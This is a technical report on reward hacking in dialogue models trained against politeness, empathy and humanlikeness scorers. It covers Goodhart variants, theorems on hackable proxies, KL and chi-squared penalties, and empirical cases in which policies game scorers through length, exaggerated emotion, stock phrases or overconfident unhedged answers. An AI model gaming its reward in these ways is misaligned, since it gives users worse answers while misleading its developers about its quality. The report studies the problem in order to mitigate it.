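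All of these results compare a proxy with a "true reward", meaning whatever the designers want. For an attribute score, the true reward could be the attribute as people judge it, in which case only the scorer's mistakes matter. It could also be the overall quality of the reply, which makes even a flawless politeness score an imperfect proxy because it leaves out relevance. A theorem about "reward hacking" that takes overall quality as the true reward therefore covers both scoring mistakes and real conflicts between goals, without distinguishing between them.

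### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In the regressional kind of Goodhart's law, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for high noise. A politeness classifier might give two equally polite replies 0.78 and 0.84 by chance, and training would reinforce the second. If goal and noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, a reply that scores 2 is worth 1 on average, which is still better than an average reply. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind to correct, because the designer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a high score. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, questions whether Goodhart's law was ever about this effect.

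The extremal kind arises when optimisation leaves the range in which the measure tracked the goal. Suppose the classifier was trained on messages with at most two apologies, where more apologies meant more politeness. It may then give its top score to a reply with nine apologies. Gao and colleagues explained over-optimisation this way, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives the same account of learned scorers in general. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour can change sharply.

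Causal failures happen when someone changes the measure, or something linked to it, in a way that breaks its link with the goal. People who have followed a story tend to ask about its details, so replies that contain follow-up questions tend to be relevant. A model rewarded for asking questions can learn to add "And how did that make you feel?" to any reply, relevant or not.

Adversarial failures involve another agent with its own aims. Annotators paid by the item might save time by marking every reply that contains "sorry" as polite, and the scorer would learn their shortcut. Manheim and Garrabrant also count the "cobra effect" as adversarial, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A policy in training need not have aims of its own to look like a cobra breeder, because the update reinforces whatever scored well. Most failures of attribute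 rewards are therefore easier to understand as extremal or causal.

### Almost every proxy is hackable in principle

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. Let $J_a(\pi)$ be the expected attribute score under policy $\pi$ and $J_h(\pi)$ the expected quality. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

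$$J_a(\pi)<J_a(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_h(\pi)>J_h(\pi').$$

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the score and lowers quality. Its main theorem concerns any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the set leaves room for small changes in every direction. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them values all the policies equally.

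The proof rests on the fact that expected rewards are linear. For a single context with finitely many replies, it comes down to a piece of geometry. Treat the scores of all the replies as a vector, subtract their plain average, and call the result $\tilde a$. Do the same for quality to get $\tilde h$, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the two vectors. Now change the reply probabilities by a small step in the direction

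$$\delta=\frac{\tilde a}{|\tilde a|}-\frac{\tilde h}{|\tilde h|}.$$

The entries of $\delta$ sum to zero, so the probabilities still sum to one. Per unit of step, the expected score changes by $|\tilde a|(1-\cos\theta)$ and expected quality by $-|\tilde h|(1-\cos\theta)$. The score therefore rises and quality falls unless $\theta=0$, which requires $a(y)=c\,h(y)+d$ for some positive $c$. With many contexts, $c$ must be the same in all of them, though $d$ may vary. A politeness score would meet this condition only if an extra 0.1 of politeness came with the same extra quality in every reply to every message.

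The theorem applies to language models because they normally give every possible reply some probability. It still applies when the policies are limited to those with nearly the highest score, or to those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets.

A finite set of policies, however, always has a useful unhackable proxy, as Skalse and colleagues prove. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, a reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. If the robot can act randomly, even the first reward is hackable. Always cleaning the kitchen, and the attic half the time, is worth 1.5 to the owner but scores 0.5, while cleaning only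 the attic is worth 1 and scores 1. A dialogue model samples its replies, so it is like the random robot. A developer choosing among five saved versions of a model does face a finite set, but politeness may not be an unhackable proxy for that set.

If a proxy is hackable, a harmful change exists, but training may never make it. In the four-reply example, style and relevance are hackable from the start, yet mild optimisation improves relevance. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and recommend limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

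*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports the second option with what it calls Goldilocks' law. Under certain conditions, however little information a proxy can carry about the true reward, some proxy improves on the status quo if optimisation is weak enough. The paper also argues that a sufficiently capable agent maximising such a proxy would cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carried an astronomical amount of information. That warning concerns agents with great power over the world. For a chatbot that can only write replies, Goldilocks' law is the useful part, although it does not show where a developer should stop optimising.

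### When the reward leaves attributes out

A reward for one attribute also leaves out the others that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this as a problem of shared resources. The world has $L$ attributes, $s_1,\dots,s_L$, and utility $U(s)$ increases with each of them. A constraint $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ also increases with each attribute, means that more of one eventually requires less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value $b_i$. The reward increases with some attributes and does not depend on the rest.

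If optimisation settles at a state $s^*$, every ignored attribute is at its floor, $s^*_k=b_k$. If an ignored attribute were above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource. Using that resource on a rewarded attribute would raise the reward, so $s^*$ could not have been the optimum.

Utility may still be higher at $s^*$ than at the start. A further theorem gives a condition under which the outcome must be bad. The condition is that, for every level of utility $u$, the feasible states worth at least $u$ form a compact set, which means loosely that pushing any attribute too far makes the state either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any $u$, optimising any incomplete reward eventually takes utility to $u$ or below, provided that the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough. Without compactness there is no such guarantee. Diminishing returns and rising costs tend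 to make these sets compact. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a recommender system divides users' limited attention among advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Optimisation eventually did harm whichever two attributes they rewarded.

In dialogue, length is the most obvious shared resource. If replies are limited to 30 tokens, each courteous phrase leaves less room for information. If every such phrase also keeps raising the score, the theorem predicts that the information will disappear. This argument fails without a tight limit. In the railway example, the polite but empty reply could have included the platform number without becoming less polite. However, length is not the only possible constraint. A classifier that scores the reply as a whole may give a lower score when a plain sentence dilutes the courtesy, so adding information can reduce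 the score even in a long reply.

The theorem does not apply to the KL allowance, although the allowance also looks like a shared resource. The proof assumes that reducing relevance frees something the policy can use for style. But making replies less relevant than the reference model's is itself a departure from that model, so it can use up some of the allowance. If style and relevance are independent among the reference model's replies to each context, the optimal policy leaves expected relevance unchanged, whatever the allowance. The loss is that the same allowance could have been used to increase relevance. Whether relevance falls depends on its covariance with the score.

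The severity of the harm also depends on how bad the worst response can be. A wrong answer about medication could do great harm, while an irrelevant remark in small talk does little, so the prediction of severe harm applies more readily to medical advice than to casual chat.

The same model also predicts when a reward does no harm. If the optimiser holds every ignored attribute constant, and the reward values the others correctly given those constants, each gain in reward is a gain in utility. Constrained training aims at something similar. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also define the sensitivity of an attribute as

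$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

the value gained per unit of resource. Suppose that the reward covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities and that the optimiser wastes nothing. Small enough gains in reward then raise utility, given smooth functions with diminishing returns. An accurate but curt assistant could thus benefit from some politeness training. As its manners improve, further courtesy becomes worth less, and its developers should change the reward or stop.

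### Correlation under the reference model

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider Skalse and colleagues' standard too strict to use in practice. Designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in behaviour they have seen, so Laidlaw and colleagues require only a positive correlation, $r$, between proxy and true reward under a base policy, which in dialogue is usually the reference model. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of their test cases, a traffic simulator, higher average speeds correlated with shorter journeys. Cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway flowed freely while the cars waiting behind them never moved.

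This definition would probably exclude the legal-reasoning case, in which the correlation between reward and accuracy was near zero throughout training. It is also narrower than Khalaf and colleagues' definition, which applies once true reward passes its peak. In the four-reply example, only theirs applies while relevance is past its peak but still above its starting level.

A positive correlation yields a guarantee. For a single reply, with $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_h$ the standard deviations of score and quality under the reference model,

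$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[h]}{\sigma_h}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[a]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[a]}{\sigma_a}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y(\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is another measure of distance from the reference model. Quality must improve if the score has risen enough relative to that distance.

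To prove it, rescale score and quality to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference model, and subtract $r$ times quality from the score. The remainder has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's mean by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any increase in the score beyond that must come from an increase in quality.

For the four replies, where $r=0.30$, the bound guarantees a gain in relevance of at least 0.020 at $\lambda=2$, and the actual gain is 0.033. At $\lambda=4$ the guaranteed gain is only 0.001, although the actual gain is 0.040. At $\lambda=10$ the bound allows a fall of up to 1.19, which is uninformative because relevance is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

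The correlation $r$ also pools all contexts, so it can be positive even when optimisation does harm from the first step, as in the earlier case of complaints and small talk. The theorem would still hold, but the guaranteed gain would never be above zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that training should penalise $\chi^2$ divergence instead of KL divergence. If a policy moves all its probability to replies that the reference model gives once in 22,000 times, the KL divergence is only 10 nats, but the $\chi^2$ divergence is about 22,000. They tested this on a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The reference model earned a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty cut this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best $\chi^2$ penalty 16.94, as medians of five runs. Each penalty prevented the collapse, but the difference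 between them is only about half the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27).

When each training example is one reply to a fixed context, a penalty that compares the probabilities of replies is enough to guard against a loss of true reward. In a conversation of several turns, if the model's early replies shape what the user writes next, small changes in them can lead to very different conversations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty based only on the model's choices at each turn can then guarantee against such a loss. The penalty would also have to account for how often each kind of conversation arises.

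Later work builds on the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxies cannot be hacked under that definition. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against every plausible reward that correlates well enough with the true one, so that the policy does not depend on a single flawed score.

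### Rare but enormous scoring errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the scorer sometimes makes enormous mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, some policy has a mean score above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference model below $\varepsilon$.

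The proof uses a policy that gives very high-scoring replies a very small share of the time. Suppose scores above $t$ occur with probability $t^{-3}$ under the original policy. A new policy that produces scores above 1,000 once in 1,000 replies, instead of once in a billion, raises the mean by about 1.5 with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats from the original. Producing scores above a million once in a million replies raises the mean by the same amount with a divergence of 0.00003 nats. With an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$, the divergence would be about 1 nat in both cases.

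If true value is not itself heavy-tailed, it cannot differ much between the reference model and a policy this close to it, so replies are neither better nor worse than before. The outcome that Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart" is therefore a failure to improve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, under which over-optimisation is useless, from a strong form, under which it is harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the tail of the gap between goal and measure determines which form holds, and that long tails can make optimisation counterproductive.

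The heavy-tail result does not apply to most attribute scores, because they are bounded. A classifier probability lies between 0 and 1, so a policy within 0.01 nats of the reference model can raise its mean by at most about 0.07, by Pinsker's inequality. A judge's rating from 1 to 10 is also bounded. If developers use the classifier's log-odds instead of its probability, the score is no longer bounded. GRPO still bounds the advantages in each update. In a group of 64 replies, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{63}$, or about 7.9, however large the raw score.

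Learned reward models often have no fixed limits on their scores, so Kwa and colleagues examined two of them, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts from a chat model, the larger one's scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Scores on random tokens looked normal for the smaller model and were ambiguous for the larger. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A chat model that produced the best one 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original and raised the mean score by only about 0.02. They could not search every sequence, so a more extreme one may exist.

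Limiting a score's range can create a different problem by hiding how much worse some bad outcomes are than others. Kwa and colleagues note that a trading agent with clipped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. Likewise, a useless answer about medication and a dangerous one may receive the same low score on a relevance scale from 0 to 1.

Light-tailed error alone does not ensure safety. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises expected true value without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation, which contradicts that prediction, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depended on quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account that does not assume independence.

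Optimising a score can favour worse replies even when the scorer is right on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer is exact except when quality lies between −1 and 1, where it adds noise with mean 0 and variance 4. The highest scores then go to replies from the noisy range, even though better replies exist. As optimisation increases, expected quality approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better replies within the noisy range are still more likely to get the highest scores. If the noise instead affected only replies with quality between −2 and −1, expected quality would approach −1, below the original average of 0. A politeness classifier that is reliable on specific answers but erratic on vague ones could therefore favour vague answers, even with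 no bias towards them.

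## What attribute scorers reward by mistake

Besides being noisy, real scorers make systematic mistakes. A scorer trained on labelled text learns whatever separates the labels, whether or not that belongs to the attribute. If the polite replies in the training data are longer than the rude ones, length also predicts the label. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists five surface features that reward models can favour: length, the number of paragraphs, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks and bold type. A program can count all five, and a policy can add any of them to a reply on almost any subject. The labels may come from paid annotators, another model or users' reactions in an app, and each source introduces its own patterns.

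### Scoring a reply without the conversation

The railway company's politeness classifier received the reply and nothing else. With a scorer of this kind, $a(x,y)$ is just $a(y)$. For the same reply in two conversations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the formula for the best policy then gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x_1)}{\pi^*(y\mid x_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_2)}\cdot\frac{Z(x_2)}{Z(x_1)}.$$

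The last fraction is the same for every reply, so only the reference model can make a reply fit the conversation. As $\beta$ shrinks, the policy converges on the highest-scoring reply, which is the same in every conversation. Su and colleagues' chatbot was moving toward a single reply when it added "I like him" to its answers.

The most detailed comparison of scoring with and without context is in *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training a companion chatbot. The researchers started from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and rewarded it for empathy and for sounding human. The "humanlike" reward was 1 if a scorer judged that a person had written the reply, and 0 otherwise.

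The first scorers were existing language models given written instructions. The reward kept rising while the replies grew strange. One reply, translated, is a speech against "secular morality" that ends by calling the user "You, the socially anxious, you, my friend, you, my hero, you, my light". Gemini 2.5 Pro classified it as human with a confidence of 95 out of 100. Its instructions were to look for fragmented sentences and exaggerated emotion. It detected the fragments and treated them as evidence of a person overcome by feeling.

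Zhang and colleagues then trained two scorers. The first received isolated replies, each labelled as written by a person or a model. The second also received the conversation. To create the second scorer's training data, the researchers replaced the last reply in human conversations with a model's, and swapped users' final messages between conversations so that a natural reply followed the wrong message. They tested all the scorers on ordinary examples and on strange replies that had fooled the prompted judge.

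| Scorer | Accuracy on ordinary examples | Accuracy on strange replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained, reply and conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The reply-only scorer is clearly the best on these figures, but using it in reinforcement learning led to what Zhang and colleagues call severe reward hacking. The replies sounded natural but were logically inconsistent. They found that only the scorer with access to the conversation was usable, although they give no ratings to show how large the difference was.

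The strange replies were a poor guide because they came from attacking a different scorer. They are odd even in isolation, so a reply-only scorer can learn to recognise them. That scorer fails on natural sentences that don't fit the conversation, and a test made of isolated sentences cannot measure this. The context-aware scorer also has a weakness: it classified more than two-thirds of the strange replies as human, so a longer or stronger training run might have produced them again. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 96 strange replies, so small differences between the prompted judges mean little.

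Another way to tie a score to the conversation is to check whether the reply carries information about the message it answers. *CDL* (2020) paired a reward for expressing a chosen emotion with a reward for replies from which a second model could reconstruct the user's message. "That's so sad" would score low, because it could answer thousands of messages. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar check into the training of the reward model. A decoder predicts the prompt's intent from the answer, and its error is used to train the reward model. With this addition, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. A model could exploit this kind of check by repeating the question, which would also make reconstruction easy.

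A coherence term in the reward does not guarantee relevance either. *Natural Language Generation Using Reinforcement Learning with External Rewards* (2019) rewarded both emotional tone and semantic coherence. When a customer praised a shooting range, the trained model replied with equally warm praise for a restaurant, including its "limited menu" and fresh food.

### How much of the attribute to reward

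*MojiTalk* (2017) used a classifier's probability that a reply matched a chosen emoji as the reward, and *Learning to Generate Prompts for Dialogue Generation through Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used the probability of a chosen emotion. These probabilities measure how certain the classifier is, not how strong the emotion is. "I'm a little sad today" is mild, yet a classifier could be almost sure that it expresses sadness. Training on the probability therefore favours replies that express the emotion unmistakably, which a model can do by exaggerating.

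In an experiment outside dialogue, *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) rewarded a model for text that a classifier labelled very negative, without keeping the model close to its original distribution. One sample begins, "You're disgusting. It's like crap. I hate it so much." The paper's own method, which does keep the model close, produced "I had a horrible day in my life" and went on to describe the day. *MojiTalk* warned that because its reward had nothing to do with the quality of the reply, the model might "quickly deteriorate to some generic responses", so training kept a second objective based on human replies.

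Developers can reward a target level instead of the maximum. Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, did this for a model that rewrites text at a chosen level of readability. Write $i(y)$ for the measured intensity of a reply and $i^*$ for the target. Their reward is a bell curve,

$$r(y)=\exp\left(-\frac{(i(y)-i^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

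which equals 1 at the target and falls on either side, faster when $\sigma$ is small. They combined it with rewards for typical vocabulary and for keeping the original meaning.

In the earlier example with four replies, rewarding style itself with $\lambda=20$ gave the stock phrase a probability of 86% and reduced mean relevance to 0.30. With a target of 0.70 and $\sigma=0.15$, the stock phrase, which has a style of 0.95, earns only 0.25. The policy then gives the stylish, relevant reply almost every time, and mean relevance is 0.90. This works because the stock phrase overshoots the target. The target removes the incentive to exaggerate style but does not reward relevance, so a different stock phrase with a style of exactly 0.70 would earn the full reward, and its odds against the relevant reply would stay as they were in the reference model.

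A single target for all conversations creates another problem. Suppose a message about a bereavement calls for an emotional intensity of 0.8 and a question about a pharmacy's opening hours calls for 0.1. With a fixed target of 0.45 and the same $\sigma$, a reply at the ideal level in either conversation earns only 0.07. The policy learns to show too little emotion to the bereaved user and too much when answering the pharmacy question. The target $i^*(x)$ has to depend on the conversation $x$, and someone has to supply it. Zhang and colleagues point out that even one user's needs vary. A person who says they like enthusiastic replies may want calm, practical ones when under stress.

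Current reward models adapt only partly to what a message requires. *RMGAP* (2026) tests this with sets of four answers in different styles, each paired with a prompt that it suits. For a definition of armed robbery, one prompt requires precise legal wording and another requires an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a recent open reward model, averaged 70.0%, and an older model from the same series averaged 64.7%. *CARMO* (2024) argues formally that scorers with fixed criteria fail in this way. If good answers in the training data often contained bullet points, a fixed rule that rewards bullet points will lower accuracy on questions where they don't help.

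Some researchers use the context to choose the target emotion. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), the preferred recording is the one whose emotion is closest to a human speaker's. The compared recordings contain the same words, so this preference does not reward changes in wording. Other researchers score the effect on the listener. For a counselling model, *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) had a judge predict, on a scale from 1 to 5, how strong the help-seeker's negative emotion would be by the end of the conversation, with lower scores being better. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) sampled several replies to the same message and compared the emotion each produced in a simulated user.

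Measuring a reply's effect on distress avoids rewarding emotional language for its own sake, but a comforting falsehood may lower predicted distress as well as good advice does. None of these studies trained a dialogue model to maximise the emotional intensity of its own replies, so we can only infer how such a reward would affect relevance. A judge took the emotional excess of the speech about secular morality for a human quality, which suggests what might happen.

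### Raw scores, verdicts and reference answers

Zhang and colleagues set the empathy reward to 1 if the policy's reply was judged more empathetic than a reference answer to the same message, and 0 otherwise. The judge was a generative reward model, which writes out an analysis before giving a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference answers, and the researchers chose ones rated 3 out of 5, so the standard was decent but beatable.

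For comparison, they used the same preference data to fine-tune WorldPM-72B, a scalar reward model, which outputs a number without any analysis. It picked the better of two replies 98.0% of the time on familiar data and 78.3% of the time on replies from another model, compared with 93.3% and 69.0% for the generative scorer. The generative scorer faced a stricter test, because it had to choose correctly in both orders of presentation. Random guessing would pass that test only a quarter of the time.

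In reinforcement learning, the ranking reversed. With WorldPM's raw score as the reward, replies grew within a few steps to the maximum length allowed, whatever their content, under both GRPO and its variant DAPO. With the generative scorer, the reward rose steadily, without the sudden jumps seen with WorldPM. Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to their preference data, in which the better answers were usually longer. Since both scorers learned from those data, their accuracy on similar data could not predict which one a policy would exploit.

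The generative scorer also had reference answers and a binary reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of written analysis. Further runs with WorldPM partly separate these factors. Reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples without a reference answer, and after about 4,000 when the reward was the estimated probability of beating a reference. Turning that probability into a binary reward delayed hacking further. Neither change removed the model's preference for length.

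The formula for the best policy suggests why probability and binary rewards helped. Suppose two replies beat the reference by 2 and 8 points of raw score, the second only because it is much longer. With $\beta=1$, using the raw score as the reward multiplies the odds of the longer reply against the shorter by $e^6$, or about 400. Using a probability computed with the logistic function gives the shorter reply a reward of 0.88 and the longer one almost 1, which multiplies the odds by only 1.13. A binary reward is 1 for both replies and leaves the odds unchanged.

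The choice between probabilities and binary rewards matters more with GRPO, because it magnifies small differences within a group, which may be due to length. With binary rewards, if every reply in a group beats the reference, the rewards are all 1, the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the policy. Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that binary rewards match how people compare answers. In either case, a binary reward also stops providing a training signal once the policy passes easily, and the researchers removed prompts on which it already did well.

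The generative scorer was itself trained partly by reinforcement learning, so it needed a safeguard too. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded it only for correct verdicts, the reward soon levelled off and accuracy on held-out examples fell. They prevented this decline by multiplying the reward by a measure of how sound the scorer's reasoning was.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as the judge, rated the finished chatbot's replies above the original model's in 79.9% of comparisons on empathy. This is weak evidence, because Gemini also generated the reference answers. On a separate test of persona consistency, recall, sense of time and common sense in long conversations, the original model scored 45.5%. Supervised fine-tuning, which came before any reward was used, cut this to 29.1%, the largest loss measured. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 34.5%. These percentages fit a test of 55 questions, which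 would mean that fine-tuning lost nine correct answers and reinforcement learning recovered three. The researchers blame the fine-tuning data, which contained far more role-play than companion conversations.

### Length as a confounder

WorldPM's bias was extreme, but many scorers give longer replies higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between score and length of 0.27 to 0.47 in recent reward models. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), even the best of several scorers trained to ignore length had a correlation of 0.47 with it. *Deep RL with Hierarchical Action Exploration for Dialogue Generation* (2023) deliberately rewarded length, counting it as a sign of engagement in its empathy reward.

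A correlation between length and score does not prove that a scorer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues checked their data by hand and found that the longer replies often were better. An apology with a specific offer of help takes more words than a bare "sorry". Length becomes a confounder when the policy can get the same extra score by adding words without offering help.

An obvious way to discourage long replies is to subtract a penalty for each token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps against a general reward model. They tested penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each level. The strongest penalty shortened replies from an average of 204 tokens to 170. The model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set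 of general-knowledge questions answered in free text, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right.

Without the length penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not fall under the penalty, which makes a general loss of knowledge unlikely. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models treat unhedged answers as confident and score them highly. They use the term "reward bias substitution" for the general pattern in which correcting one bias moves the optimisation pressure to another. The experiment cannot show that the pressure moved because the reward model favoured confidence, since words such as "possibly" may have been the easiest to cut.

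A length penalty could also favour agreeing with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people who described a dispute in which other readers had judged them at fault. Replies that endorsed the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

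They also re-examined a published correction that removes the part of each score that length predicts. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 on a set of open-ended prompts. But that figure pooled all the prompts, which was misleading, as in the earlier case of complaints and small talk. Among replies to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now tended to score shorter replies higher, and for three of them this bias was larger than the original one, whichever direction that had been in.

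Testing a corrected scorer on a fixed set of replies cannot show whether the correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases that differ only in the reference model. Even if the true reward is known, every measurement on the fixed set is the same in all four cases, yet training improves the policy cleanly in one case and makes it worse in another. They recommend testing a correction on replies the policy produces after optimisation, and measuring other likely biases at the same time.

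### Empathy scorers against human judgments

Length also complicates the most recent test of empathy scorers, which Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran alongside their training experiments on warmth in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They collected about 1,000 everyday problems and factual questions and had language models write three answers to each. Two were similar in length and content, but one was empathetic and the other detached. The third was short and neutral. Three to five people rated each answer's empathy from 1 to 5, and no one saw two answers to the same question. Each scorer then had to pick the more empathetic answer in a pair, as determined by the median human ratings.

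The scorers included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges, a classifier that Shi and colleagues trained on about 45,000 texts with human empathy ratings, and SocioT Warmth, an existing metric computed from the small language model GPT-2.

| Scorer | All pairs | Empathetic vs detached, similar length | Empathetic vs short neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocioT Warmth | 31% | 51% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 57% | 99% |
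| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 76% | 61% | 91% |

The overall figures average an easy comparison and a hard one. In one easy pair, a user who gardens to cope with a difficult time asks for help adding up some flowers, and the neutral answer is "You planted 90 geraniums and 50 petunias, totaling 140 flowers." The empathetic answer is several times longer. A scorer that always chose the longer answer would probably also do very well on such pairs, so near-perfect agreement on them is weak evidence that the judges recognize empathy. On pairs of similar length, the judges agreed with people only 57% to 60% of the time. Shi and colleagues counted near-ties as disagreements, which lowers these figures, and medians of a few ratings are noisy, so the judges may be somewhat better than the figures suggest.

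SocioT Warmth seems to have the opposite bias from WorldPM. Among eight short replies that Shi and colleagues wrote as probes, "Just OK." had the highest warmth score, 0.187. The longest reply, which expresses sympathy and offers to listen, had the lowest score, 0.091. A policy trained on this metric might well learn to be curt.

The pairs of similar length are the more informative test for reinforcement learning, because once a policy has learned to be empathetic, the scorer has to rank replies that differ only slightly. A high correlation on a mixed dataset does not show that a scorer can do this. The trained classifier's scores correlated at 0.82 with human ratings across conversations, essays and single remarks, but the classifier ordered only 61% of the similar-length pairs as people did.

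## Early experiments with politeness, gendered style, emotion and harmlessness

Two early studies trained chatbots with the same method, using classifier scores as the reward, but reported different effects on quality. In 2018, Niu and Bansal reported politer replies with no loss of quality. In 2020, Su and colleagues applied the method to gendered style and emotion and reported a large loss. Both teams used small recurrent networks, which transformers have since displaced, so their ratings are weak evidence of the quality of current models. The difference in results still shows how much the outcome can depend on details of training.

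### Politer replies at no measured cost

The method, Polite-RL, adds a politeness reward to ordinary imitation training. One loss, $L_{\text{ML}}$, raises the probability of the reply that a person wrote in each conversation. The other, $L_{\text{RL}}$, is the reward loss shown earlier. Training minimises

$$L=L_{\text{ML}}+w\,L_{\text{RL}}.$$

Niu and Bansal set the weight $w$ to 2.0 after light tuning. (They call it $\beta$, but this report uses $\beta$ for the KL coefficient.) They use no KL penalty, so only the imitation loss keeps the model's replies relevant.

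The conversations came from film scripts, but the politeness classifier was trained on requests posted on Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. A version trained only on Wikipedia was right 85.0% of the time on Wikipedia requests and 70.2% of the time on Stack Exchange requests. Film dialogue is even less like Wikipedia requests. The classifier gave "they were in a car accident" a politeness score of 0.10, which counts as very rude.

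Human raters scored each system's replies to 300 contexts on a scale of 1 to 5. One of the other systems was trained only to imitate human replies in conversations, with each reply labeled for politeness. Another always answered with one of ten stock sentences, such as "thanks for the answer."

| System | Politeness (raters) | Quality (raters) | Politeness (classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.11 | 3.42 | 0.49 |
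| Polite-RL | 3.50 | 3.54 | 0.61 |
| Imitation with politeness labels | 3.63 | 3.39 | 0.72 |
| Ten stock sentences | 3.66 | 2.99 | 0.93 |

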